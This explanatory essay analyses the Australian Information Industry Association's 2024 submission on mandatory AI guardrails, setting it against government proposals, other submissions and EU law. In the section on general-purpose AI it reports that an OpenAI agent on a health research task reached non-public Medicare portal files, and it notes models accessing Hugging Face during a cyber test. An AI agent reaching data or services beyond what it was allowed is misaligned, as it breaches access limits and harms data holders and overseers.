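# The Australian Information Industry Association's 2024 submission on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

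## What the government proposed in 2024, and where the AIIA stood

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), an industry body for technology companies, supports regulating artificial intelligence in principle. But its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings*, dated 4 October 2024, asked the Australian government to define high-risk AI more narrowly and to lighten the duties, called guardrails, that would apply to it. The AIIA opposed a standalone AI Act and preferred a "narrowly scoped Option 2", a framework law that would take effect through existing statutes.

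The AIIA was responding to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a proposals paper that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in September 2024. The government had opened a consultation on AI in 2023, and in January 2024 the department published the *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*. Its main finding was that existing rules did not fully address the risks of AI. The government wanted AI in high-risk settings to be safe and reliable, and wanted to leave low-risk uses largely alone. In 2024 it seemed to be heading towards binding rules, but in December 2025 it decided not to proceed with either the guardrails or an AI Act.

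Privacy, consumer, discrimination and sector-specific laws already apply to AI in Australia. The department complained that many of these laws apply to the business that uses a system rather than the company that built it, and that they tend to operate after someone has been harmed. It proposed duties that companies would have to meet before a system reached the market, as makers of medical products already must.

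### How the department defined high risk

For AI with known or foreseeable uses, the department tied risk to the use and not to the technology. Each organisation would assess its own use against six principles, which cover the risk of:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law, or under Australia's international human rights obligations;
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
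- (c) adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance;
- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, the environment or the rule of law;
- (f) the severity and extent of any harm under (a) to (e).

Principle (f) differs from the others because it measures the harms they identify. An organisation applying it might consider how many people a system could affect, whether some groups would suffer more than others, how likely the harm was, and how well any safeguards worked. The department wanted organisations to consider the principles "as a whole", but set no score or cut-off. It also asked whether a list of specific uses, as in the EU's AI Act and Canada's draft law, would give companies more certainty, and whether the government should ban some uses.

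The department treated general-purpose AI separately, defining it as a model that people can use, or adapt, for a variety of purposes. It argued that nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model, and that by the time a particular risk became visible, it might be too late to prevent the harm. It therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The paper is not quite consistent, because an earlier passage limits the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, a much smaller group. The department also asked whether to identify the risky models by a technical measure, such as a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations, so the question was still open when the AIIA responded.

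### The ten guardrails, and how they would apply to a hiring tool

An organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

1. Publish an accountability process covering governance, staff capability and legal compliance.
2. Run a risk management process that finds and reduces risks.
3. Secure the system, and keep track of the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.
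5. Make sure that people can oversee the system and step in.
6. Tell users about AI-enabled decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that allow third parties to check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the other duties, and certify the result.

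The department divided this work between two roles. Developers design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications. Deployers supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both. End users would have no duties under the guardrails.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and decides which candidates are suitable, and a retailer uses it to hire shop staff. The department named automated CV scanning of this kind as high-risk because it can affect a person's access to work and can discriminate against groups. Principle (a) applies because federal law prohibits discrimination by sex, race, age and disability. The department cited a hiring program that Amazon abandoned after it favoured men over women. Principle (c) also applies, since the department gave recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect on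 a person. The retailer would then consider, under principle (f), how many applicants the tool screened and how likely a wrongful rejection was. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance data would probably fall outside the high-risk definition, even if the same personnel office used it.

Once the tool counts as high-risk, the software company would have the developer's duties. It would assess the risks, document the training data, test the tool, and make sure a person could understand and override its output. The department did not say what tests a CV scanner would need, but it expected developers of facial recognition to measure accuracy across social groups, so the company would presumably compare how the tool rates similar candidates of different sexes or backgrounds. The tool would also need a conformity assessment before going on the market, but the department left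 open whether the developer, an outside body or a regulator would carry it out.

The retailer's duties as deployer are more modest. It would put someone in charge of the system, train that person to interpret the results, tell applicants that AI was helping to decide, handle their complaints, and report failures to the software company. If the retailer retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, the tool would need a new conformity assessment if the change affected compliance. The retailer might also take on the developer's duties, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model. The department acknowledged that it had not settled how much adaptation should be enough, and asked for views. The AIIA's later objections to the definition and the duties started from uncertainties like these.

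### Three ways to put the guardrails into law

The same ten duties could have quite different legal force, depending on which of three options the government chose.

Under Option 1, each government agency would review the laws it is responsible for and seek amendments to add any missing guardrails. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and the government could learn as it went. But agencies might define AI differently or not treat it as a priority. The department also noted that duties could apply before release only where an existing regime already allowed this, as the therapeutic goods regime does. A company selling software to several industries could face several versions of the same rule.

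Option 2 would put the definitions, the threshold for high risk and the guardrails into one new framework law. Its provisions would become enforceable only when Parliament amended another law to refer to them, and the existing regulator for that law would then enforce them using that law's penalties. The amended laws would share common definitions, but the department warned that the duties might not reach developers, because many existing laws do not cover them. In the hiring example, the retailer could have binding duties while the company that built the tool had none.

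Option 3 was a standalone AI Act that would be enforceable from the start and bind developers directly. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would oversee the guardrails where other regulators left gaps. The department had in mind something close to Canada's draft law, which exempts areas that other laws already cover, such as medical devices. It saw a risk of duplicated obligations and poor coordination between regulators, but thought careful drafting could reduce it. It also expected that finding or setting up a regulator would take time and money. The department did not name a preferred option, though it credited only Option 3 with consistent enforcement.

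### The AIIA and its positions before October 2024

The AIIA is a not-for-profit founded in 1978. In its submission, it said it represents around 90% of the more than one million people who work in Australian technology, and listed start-ups, universities, multinational software and hardware companies, telecommunications companies and consultancies among its members. On its website, it makes the weaker claim that it represents "a significant portion" of a workforce of more than 900,000, based on the number of technology professionals its member companies employ. The AIIA therefore speaks for employers, and the 90% figure is not evidence of what their staff think about AI regulation.

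Large firms are prominent in the AIIA's structure. In mid-2026, its National Board of Directors included people from Dell, IBM, Lenovo, Telstra and Deloitte, alongside smaller companies such as Vault Cloud and Blue Crystal Solutions. Its ACT Council, which coordinates its work in the Australian Capital Territory, had members from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Accenture, KPMG and SAP. These lists postdate the submission by more than a year and a half, so they are only a rough guide to who shaped it. Many companies of this type would be developers or deployers under the department's definitions and would have to pay for compliance.

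The AIIA also claimed a part in preparing the proposals, describing itself as "an active participant" in the temporary expert group that advised the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on guardrails. The department's *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) names twelve appointees, mostly academics along with lawyers and specialists in AI standards and responsible AI, and identifies none as an AIIA representative. The group first met on 2 February 2024 and was due to run until 30 June. The AIIA may have contributed in some other way, but the claim rests on its own account.

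The AIIA's general position is clearest in its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which it sent to a Senate inquiry in May. The AIIA said it supported regulation, but that the priority should be rapid adoption of AI and investment in it. It cited a 2022 IBM index that ranked Australia second last of thirteen countries in deploying and exploring AI, and it blamed "technophobia" for much of the demand for new rules. Its chief executive, Simon Bush, also appeared before the inquiry. AAP's *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told* reports the association's argument that talk of risk was depriving companies and workers of the benefits of AI. Australia's corporate regulator told the same inquiry that dedicated AI laws would help to protect consumers.

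The AIIA's main legal argument in May was that Australian law was mostly "technology neutral", meaning that it prohibits a result, such as discrimination, whatever tool produces it. Citing submissions by two large law firms and the Law Council of Australia, the AIIA said the law was already "reasonably exhaustive" in the harms it addressed. The department reached a different view from the same 2023 consultation, and they disagree partly about what it means for a law to cover a harm. Discrimination law applies to a biased hiring tool, but a rejected applicant who cannot see how the tool works may struggle to prove discrimination, and the department listed problems of proof among the gaps in the law. The AIIA's argument seems stronger on whether a prohibition exists than on whether people can use it or whether it prevents the harm.

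In May, the AIIA supported guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability in principle, provided that they referred directly to ISO standards and to impact assessments by the AI's builder. It accepted regulation of "clearly and narrowly delineated" high-risk scenarios. Its examples included AI for recruitment, so it agreed with the department on the hiring tool. It also recommended that businesses routinely audit their algorithms and involve independent external auditors, though in October it opposed making third-party audits compulsory.

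The AIIA looked to the UK, the US and Singapore as models because they share Australia's common law tradition and, in its view, focused on innovation. Singapore relied on voluntary guidance and a testing toolkit called AI Verify, while the US executive order that the AIIA praised required developers of the most capable models to report to the government. The UK's approach at the time left existing regulators to apply general principles in their own sectors, and the department later compared it to Option 1. By that comparison, the narrow Option 2 that the AIIA preferred in October went a little further towards new legislation than the British model it had favoured in May.

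The AIIA sounded most enthusiastic on 5 September 2024, when the department released the proposals paper. In a media release that day, the AIIA (2024) welcomed the paper and said it was pleased with the "clear definition of high-risk settings" and the ten guardrails. It urged the government to adopt the guardrails before the next election, and Bush asked the government "to move as quickly as possible to enact the mandatory guardrails". The association argued that Australians were unusually nervous about AI, and that sensible rules would give businesses and consumers the confidence to use it.

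The AIIA's emphasis had changed a month later, in October, when it called the same principles "too ambiguous" to set a proper threshold for high risk. In a passage on supply chains, it stressed "the importance of avoiding a rush into legislation" before the government had learned from implementation. The submission did not explain the change. Some of the difference in tone may be expected, because a media release on the day of publication gives a general reaction while a submission answers detailed questions, and an organisation can support a set of rules and still want to amend them. It is harder to explain why the AIIA found the definition clear in September and too ambiguous in October, when the department had not changed the text. The AIIA did not reverse its position on the choice of legislation, because its September release had not endorsed any of the three options.

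## Which uses count as high risk, and what companies should have to do

The AIIA first objected that companies could not tell from the definition of high-risk AI how many of the six principles a system had to trigger. It asked whether the principles should be read as joined by "and" or "or". If "or", a single principle would be enough, and the AIIA thought that principles (a), on human rights, and (e), on the economy, society and the environment, were so broad that they would bring in uses that carry little risk. It also objected that principle (f), on severity and extent, did not specify how severe a harm had to be.

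If "and" were read strictly, so that a use had to meet every principle to count as high risk, the guardrails would cover almost nothing. A hiring tool that discriminated against women would not count unless it also endangered applicants' health and damaged the wider economy. The department's instruction to consider the principles "as a whole" suggests instead that an organisation should weigh them all, with no single principle being decisive. This answers the AIIA's literal question, but two careful companies could still weigh the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

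Some public bodies had the same difficulty. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the corporate regulator's reply to the consultation, gives the example of AI that handles one significant part of a credit decision or insurance claim without settling the outcome. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* raises a similar doubt about a model that supplies one of many inputs to an economic forecast. But the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, broadly supported the department's approach. The corporate regulator had no obvious commercial interest in a narrow definition, so its agreement makes the AIIA's complaint about clarity hard to dismiss, although it wanted more detail and guidance, a different remedy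 from the AIIA's.

### The imminent-harm test

The AIIA wanted to raise the threshold so that a system would count as high-risk only when there was "a clear and imminent threat of harm", with the emphasis on principle (b), which concerns physical and mental health and safety. This test has some appeal as a clear rule because a company can often tell whether its product might soon injure someone, but the test works much less well for hiring software.

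Suppose, with invented figures, that a CV scanner assesses 10,000 equally qualified applicants, half of them women, and passes 30% of the men and 24% of the women to the next stage. If it had passed women at the same rate as men, another 300 would have gone through, but none of the 3,800 women it rejected can tell whether she is one of them. A small employer wouldn't notice the problem either, because a gap of six percentage points reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, only after about 440 applicants of each sex. Nobody faces a clear and imminent threat at any point, so the tool would probably not count as high risk under the AIIA's test, even though it discriminates in a way that federal law prohibits.

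The AIIA might reply that "imminent" means likely. The hiring tool could then qualify, but the test would add little, because the department had already listed likelihood among the matters to consider under principle (f). A better reply is that discrimination law already covers hiring software, and that new duties should be kept for harms that need urgent action. This is coherent, but it relies on rejected applicants to prove discrimination, and judging by the example, few could.

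The Australian Securities and Investments Commission listed poor AI advice about superannuation, Australia's system of retirement savings, as a high-risk use. It stressed the "long-tail exposure" of such losses, which a customer might not notice for decades. The regulator also described systems that each firm reasonably judges low-risk, but that could destabilise a market if many firms relied on similar models and made the same trades.

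The test is also better suited to emergencies than to a law about preparation. The guardrails were meant to apply before release, when a developer may be months away from its first customer and hardly any harm is imminent.

### The listed uses, and the exemption for cybersecurity

The AIIA proposed combining principles with a short list of "prohibited or restricted" uses, which the government would review regularly and developers could dispute. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a centre at the University of Technology Sydney whose co-director sat on the government's expert group, took a partly similar view in its own submission and warned against relying on a list alone. If the list named health care, for example, software that manages a hospital's stationery would count as high-risk, while a supermarket system that matched shoppers' faces to their social media profiles might not. The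 institute preferred to treat the setting as one factor among several. Like the AIIA, it wanted an independent body to review companies' assessments of their own risk.

The two submissions differ more on which uses belong on the list. The AIIA named four, all of which resemble practices that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans.

| AIIA's list, October 2024 | Closest ban in Article 5 | Main difference |
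|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerabilities, manipulation and subliminal techniques | Two bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | The EU bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Social scoring that decides access to services | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated detrimental treatment | The AIIA covers only access to services |
| Predictive policing of individuals based solely on profiling | Predicting crime by individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits | Very little |
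| Emotion recognition at work or in education for "strictly punitive purposes" | Emotion recognition at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The AIIA covers only punishment |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained eight bans, and the AIIA's list corresponds to five of them. It leaves out the bans on untargeted scraping of facial images, using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The AIIA's list also covers emotion recognition only when it is used for punishment, so an employer that used it to choose whom to promote would generally break EU law but fall outside the list.

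In May 2024 the AIIA had given different examples of high-risk AI: safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure, and systems for recruitment and targeted job advertisements. Those examples closely follow the EU's list of high-risk uses, which are legal but regulated. The October list includes neither recruitment nor critical infrastructure, and the AIIA did not explain why. It called the four uses examples, so others could still qualify under the principles, but the hiring tool would then have to meet the imminent-harm test. More charitably, the AIIA may have been answering the department's separate question about which uses to ban. In that case, its submission contains no list of high-risk uses, even though such a list was its main proposal for giving businesses certainty.

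The AIIA also wanted a "whitelist" of uses that serve the public good, beginning with cybersecurity. It argued that defenders need AI to keep up with attackers, and that compliance work could slow them down. It cited Colorado's AI law and Recital 55 of the EU Act as precedents, but both are narrower. The recital only excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. Colorado's 2024 law exempted security tools unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about employment. Under the AIIA's wording, software that scored staff as security threats and led to dismissals could be exempt.

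A test in 2026 exposed another difficulty with exemptions based on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber intelligence agency, reported that OpenAI models accessed Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers, during a test of their maximum cyber capability. The agency saw both opportunities and risks in such systems. A purpose-based exemption might well have covered this test, since measuring cyber capability is a cybersecurity purpose. The Human Technology Institute proposed weighing public benefit alongside possible harms in each assessment, which seems a better way to recognise useful tools.

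### General-purpose AI

The AIIA opposed treating every general-purpose model as high-risk. It argued that the risk depends on the use, and gave customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications as examples of low-risk uses. The Reserve Bank of Australia raised a similar objection, pointing out that a simple statistical model that classifies flowers might count as general-purpose under the department's definition because somebody could adapt it to classify trees.

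The Australian Securities and Investments Commission agreed with the department. It argued that the principles are based on foreseeable uses in a defined setting, so they are unlikely to capture models whose uses nobody can foresee. The Human Technology Institute had not reached a view.

The Medicare breach counts against the AIIA's position for capable agents, though it isn't evidence about flower classifiers or small chatbots. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task reached non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Anyone who classified the agent by its assigned use would probably have called it low-risk. The danger came from how the agent pursued the task, which an assessment of the task alone would miss.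 The breach fits better with the narrower category of "advanced, highly-capable" models that appears elsewhere in the department's paper.

It is less certain that the 2024 guardrails would have covered the case. The proposal applied to all general-purpose models, so the type of model would not have excluded it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted developers of these models to carry out adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour) and to manage foreseeable risks. But OpenAI is an American company, and the department had not settled whether the duties would apply abroad, a gap the corporate regulator raised. Several duties also depended on a system being placed on the market, so an agent that a company used only internally might have been exempt from them.

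Even if the guardrails had applied, they might not have prevented the breach, because a developer can test a model and miss the behaviour. They also did not clearly require a developer to report such an incident to the government. Guardrail 8 would have required deployers to report failures to developers, and Guardrail 9 would have required companies to disclose the training of the most powerful models. The department noted that the EU requires reports of serious incidents for some models, but did not expressly propose the same.

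### Who should check the system

The AIIA's most specific request about companies' duties was that the government not make third-party audits compulsory under Guardrails 4 and 10. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had not proposed to do so. Guardrail 4 does not mention outside auditors, and third-party assessment was only one option under Guardrail 10. The department acknowledged that the choice might depend on who had the expertise.

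The AIIA said that AI auditors had no agreed professional standards and no governing body to enforce them, so compulsory audits could delay products without making them safer. The Human Technology Institute agreed that AI auditing was immature. It cited as a warning New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring algorithms, where studies found that companies sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results. Yet the institute concluded that self-assessment alone would not be enough. It suggested that third parties audit most high-risk systems and that the relevant regulator audit the most dangerous ones. The Reserve Bank also favoured independent testing, through a certification scheme for AI providers.

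This argument is hard to reconcile with the AIIA's advice in May that businesses should involve external auditors. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a business can choose to do what the law should not require. But if competent auditors did not exist in October, the voluntary advice was of little use in May. In its October submission, the AIIA also asked for public funding to help small firms with AI auditing, which assumes that somebody can do the work.

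By 2026 the gap in auditing standards had partly closed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, was less than a year old when the AIIA wrote. In July 2025 the standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. This weakens the claim that auditors have no baseline standards. It does not settle how to audit a particular product, because a company can have a well-run management system and still sell a CV scanner that rates women too low. A phased approach, in which outside checks begin where accepted tests exist and expand as others develop, now seems easier to defend than relying permanently on self-assessment.

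### Training data or test results

The AIIA said that Guardrails 3 and 6 would force companies to disclose their training datasets, where the data came from and how they collected it. It argued that this would threaten trade secrets and be unhelpful, because knowing what data a model was trained on does not show how well it will perform a given task. It wanted the government to test outputs instead.

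The AIIA's description of the guardrails is only partly right. Its concern about disclosure has a basis, because Guardrail 3 states that "data sources must be disclosed" without specifying to whom. But Guardrail 3 does not state that companies must hand over the datasets. Guardrail 6 covers informing users and does not deal with training data. Guardrail 8 is more relevant, because it would have developers describe their data sources to deployers. For that duty, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expressly required that trade secrets be taken into account. Guardrail 4 already required testing, so the government did not have to choose between testing and disclosure.

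The AIIA has a good point about performance, since the most direct way to learn whether a CV scanner treats women fairly is to give it comparable applications from men and women and compare the scores. But output tests cannot show whether a developer obtained its data lawfully. The Human Technology Institute gave the example of Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from images it collected online without consent. Australia's Information Commissioner found in 2021 that Clearview had breached privacy law, and that the Australian Federal Police had its own responsibility as a user of the tool. The police could not have discovered Clearview's breach by checking whether the tool's matches were accurate. The institute wanted developers to tell deployers what kind of data they used and where it came from, and ideally to publish this information.

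### Dividing responsibility between developers and deployers

The AIIA argued that the definitions of developer and deployer overlap. A business that uses a system might become a developer if its data went back into training the model, and the AIIA thought the definition of deployer was broad enough to include end users. The department had said that the guardrails would not apply to end users, but its definitions do not clearly separate them from deployers. A sole trader who uses a chatbot to write to customers could count as an end user, because they interact with an AI product, and as a deployer, because they use it to provide a service.

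In the short term, the AIIA preferred to let contracts and procurement rules divide the work. It suggested that the department first map real supply chains and simulate the effect of its proposals, which seems sensible. Contracts are a weaker answer because a small retailer can rarely negotiate terms with a large software company, and a rejected job applicant is not a party to the contract.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission agreed that the roles needed clearer boundaries, but worried that companies would shift accountability to one another. It suggested a general safety duty on everyone in the supply chain. Financial firms already work under a comparable rule, which keeps them responsible for functions they outsource. The Human Technology Institute proposed dividing responsibility in more detail. Developers would test a system for its intended uses and guarantee its performance,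 and deployers could rely on the guarantee unless they altered the system or used it for another purpose. If the system harmed someone, the law would presume that the organisation using it to make the decision was liable, unless that organisation could show that another was responsible. In the hiring example, the applicant could pursue the retailer without first working out whose mistake it was.

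### Small firms and sandboxes

The AIIA wanted small technology firms to start with lighter duties that would increase as they grew, and to receive grants, legal help or tax relief. The department was open to some of this, and had suggested less detailed record-keeping for small and medium-sized businesses. The Human Technology Institute also supported practical help, but thought the burden would be smaller than some feared, because common uses such as data entry and marketing automation would probably not be high-risk. A start-up with five employees could sell a CV scanner to hundreds of employers, so the number of people a system affects would be a better basis for scaling duties than company size, and principle (f) already included it.

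The AIIA's other proposal for small firms was a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies try out products in real conditions before they meet every rule. The AIIA noted that the EU's AI Act required each member state to set up at least one, and named Singapore's AI Verify as a good example. But AI Verify is a testing toolkit, which companies can use without any relief from the law. Live trials also carry a risk that testing on past data does not, because a biased CV scanner could deny real applicants a job. The AIIA did not say which duties a sandbox would suspend, or what protection those applicants would have.

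## A framework or an AI Act

The AIIA was firmest about the form of the law. It opposed Option 3, the standalone AI Act, as heavy-handed and likely to stifle innovation. It argued mainly that an Act could override laws that already deal with AI, would single out one technology where the legal gap might be small, and would quickly become outdated. Most of its evidence for the last point came from the EU.

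### Overlap and the size of the gap

The AIIA named two reforms that an Act might override: changes to criminal law to cover deepfake pornography, and planned changes to the Privacy Act to make automated decisions more transparent. The first is a weak example because both laws could apply. A criminal ban punishes the person who shares a sexual deepfake, while the guardrails would make the developer of an image generator test it before release. The privacy changes are a better example, because Guardrail 6 would also require organisations to tell people about AI-enabled decisions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources acknowledged that the guardrails and the privacy changes would intersect, so the retailer in the hiring example might have to notify applicants under two laws.

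That is duplication, though, and it could also happen under Option 2, since the guardrail would be the same. For Option 3, the department said it would consider letting a sector's own law prevail over the Act, rather than the reverse, wherever that law met or exceeded the Act's standard.

The EU's experience suggests that the AIIA was right to worry about overlap. In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The amending text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets the EU limit some duties for high-risk products where product safety law already protects people at least as well. EU legislators were still sorting out the overlap two years after passing the Act. The Australian department proposed to map the overlaps in advance, which might have avoided some of this.

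The AIIA compared an AI Act to a hypothetical "Quantum Act or Biomedical Implant and Devices Act", apparently to show that legislating for each technology would be odd. But CHOICE (2024), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out in its submission that Australia already has dedicated Acts for therapeutic goods, civil aviation, insurance and gene technology. The therapeutic goods Act covers medical implants. The AIIA did not estimate the size of the gap in existing law and associated it with "unknown future risks", whereas the department had identified a current gap in laws that do not apply to developers.

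The objection to technology-specific law also applies to Option 2, which would write a definition of AI and ten duties for AI into a statute. If accepted, the objection supports Option 1.

### Does the EU's definition cover a spreadsheet?

The AIIA said that the EU's definition of AI was so loose that the EU Act would regulate "general software like an Excel auto-sum function". It blamed the terms "inference" and "autonomy". The Act defines an AI system, in part, as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Auto-sum adds figures by a rule that a programmer wrote. Recital 12, which was already part of the Act when the AIIA wrote its submission, states that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

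Later guidance is more explicit. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude basic data processing from the definition and give standard spreadsheet software without AI features as an example. The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *What is an AI system?*, lists Excel formulas among the exclusions. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a court seems very unlikely to conclude from the recital that auto-sum is AI.

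The AIIA's broader complaint about ambiguity is better supported. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds that the definition "leaves many unanswered questions". The difficult cases are simple statistical models, such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a few weighted factors. The Commission excluded some uses of logistic regression because, in its view, they do not go beyond basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act still covers the method when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public assistance. A CV scanner that fits a logistic regression to past hiring decisions would raise the same doubt, and it could discriminate as easily as a more complicated model.

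The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to have no duties under the Act, because the duties depend mainly on the use, so meeting the definition does not by itself create much work. The definition also isn't a reason to prefer Option 2, because the government would have needed one under either option, and the department's glossary used nearly the same wording, taken from the OECD.

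### The computing threshold

The AIIA's second example was the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which it criticised for "conflating computational capacity with risk". The threshold refers to the total number of calculations used to train a model, not the speed of the computers, although the department's glossary confusingly defined FLOPS as operations per second. A group of computers performing 10^19 operations a second would reach the threshold in about 12 days, and a group a tenth as fast would take almost four months. The law would treat the resulting models alike.

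A common estimate of the total multiplies three numbers: the model's parameters, which are the values that training adjusts; the tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data; and six. The six is there because each parameter takes about two operations per token to process the text and about four more to work out the adjustment. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

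6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model was therefore almost four times over the threshold before the AIIA made its submission.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it passes the computation threshold, and its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The provider can argue under Article 52 that its model, exceptionally, does not present such risks. The European Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other criteria.

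The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. This comment concerns a lower threshold, 10^23, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model that used ten times that amount but could only transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose.

The AIIA's prediction that the 10^25 threshold "may soon become obsolete" has held up well. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were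 expected to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to updating it.

But the EU could change the threshold without a new Act. Article 51 empowers the Commission to amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as hardware and algorithms improve. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25, so the Commission had not used that power. The AIIA itself recommended delegated legislation to keep Australia's rules current, though elsewhere in the submission it complained about the costs of the EU Act "when paired with delegated legislation". Australia's department had only asked whether to use a threshold, and a framework law could contain one as easily as an AI Act.

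### The burden of proof

The AIIA also warned that EU law would reverse the burden of proof in some lawsuits, so that claimants would no longer have to prove parts of their case. That rule comes from the EU's Product Liability Directive, not its AI Act. The directive covers compensation for defective products. The EU was still finishing it when the AIIA wrote its submission, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An Australian AI Act would not have had to copy the rule, and the department had not proposed to.

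The AIIA's summary also makes the rule seem harsher than it is. The directive normally requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. The claimant must still show that the defect or link is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which the AIIA cited, argued that this effectively reverses the burden of proof for complex products, and for complex AI products it may come close to doing so in practice.

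The two laws are connected because a court can also presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements, which could include those in the AI Act. The AIIA was right that companies would have to consider both laws together. However, the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data. It does not compensate people for discrimination alone, so the women rejected by a biased CV scanner could not use it.

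### What the AIIA wanted instead

The AIIA's narrow version of Option 2 was a framework of common principles that each sector would apply according to its own risks. It would cover testing, transparency and accountability, and would bring some order to the rules on data, which the AIIA considered scattered across privacy, copyright, cybersecurity and consumer data laws. The AIIA warned against "scope creep" that would turn Option 2 into Option 3 in practice.

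The AIIA also asked the government to "enact an effective regulatory body or mechanism" that would balance innovation with consumer safety and consult industry. But in the department's paper, an independent AI regulator belonged to Option 3, not Option 2. "Mechanism" could mean only a forum to coordinate regulators, but the AIIA did not describe the body's powers or how it would relate to existing regulators. If the body could enforce the guardrails, the AIIA's proposal would be closer to an AI Act than its name suggests.

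In another passage, however, the AIIA wrote that "rather than explicit legislation", the framework should consist of principles and outcomes, with standards supplying the detail. Read literally, this contradicts its support for Option 2, which is legislation. The department said that regulators could refer to the framework in guidance, but that this would not be binding. A framework that existed only in guidance would not have produced the mandatory guardrails that the AIIA had urged the government a month earlier to enact.

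The AIIA more likely wanted a short statute that sets goals and leaves the methods to technical standards, as legislators often do. For the CV scanner, the law could require the developer to test for discrimination by sex, and a standard could specify the sample size and the acceptable gap in pass rates. The standard would be easier to update than a statute. This approach would still need explicit legislation on which standard applies, who can change it and what happens to a company that ignores it. It would also need good standards, and the AIIA argued in the same submission, when it opposed compulsory audits, that the infrastructure for AI standards was still developing.

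The narrow version also keeps Option 2's main weakness, its limited reach over developers. The AIIA wanted separate obligations for model developers, application developers and deployers, but did not explain how such a framework would bind either group of developers.

### The case for an Act

Several organisations outside the technology industry reached the opposite conclusion on the same day. CHOICE argued that consumers are best protected when the same law applies across markets, and that sector-by-sector reform would protect people in some markets long before others. It thought an Act could do everything a framework law could, without the gaps in enforcement. The department had cited the *Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014*, which gives regulators a common set of powers, as an example of framework legislation. CHOICE replied that this law had tidied up existing regimes, whereas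 AI needed new rules and new ways of enforcing them.

CHOICE wanted an AI Commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers, and a digital ombudsman so that consumers would not have to work out whether a complaint was about privacy, discrimination or consumer law. It addressed duplication only briefly, saying that "appropriate legislative design" would avoid it. It also cited its own early 2024 online survey of 1,058 households, in which 77% agreed that the government should require businesses to assess the risks of AI products before release. This is evidence of support for duties before release, but it doesn't show that the public prefers one form of legislation, and CHOICE quoted no results in which respondents weighed the duties against any cost.

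The Australian Academy of Science (2024) thought an Act would be the most adaptable and consistent option, whereas the AIIA thought an Act would become outdated. Neither gave much evidence. Parliament could keep the definitions in one place and update them there under both Option 2 and Option 3, so the difference in adaptability is probably small. The Academy conceded that an Act would take the longest to implement and called this "a substantial risk", because it considered the guardrails urgent. The department was less sure that an Act would be slowest, since the other two options would require changes to many separate laws.

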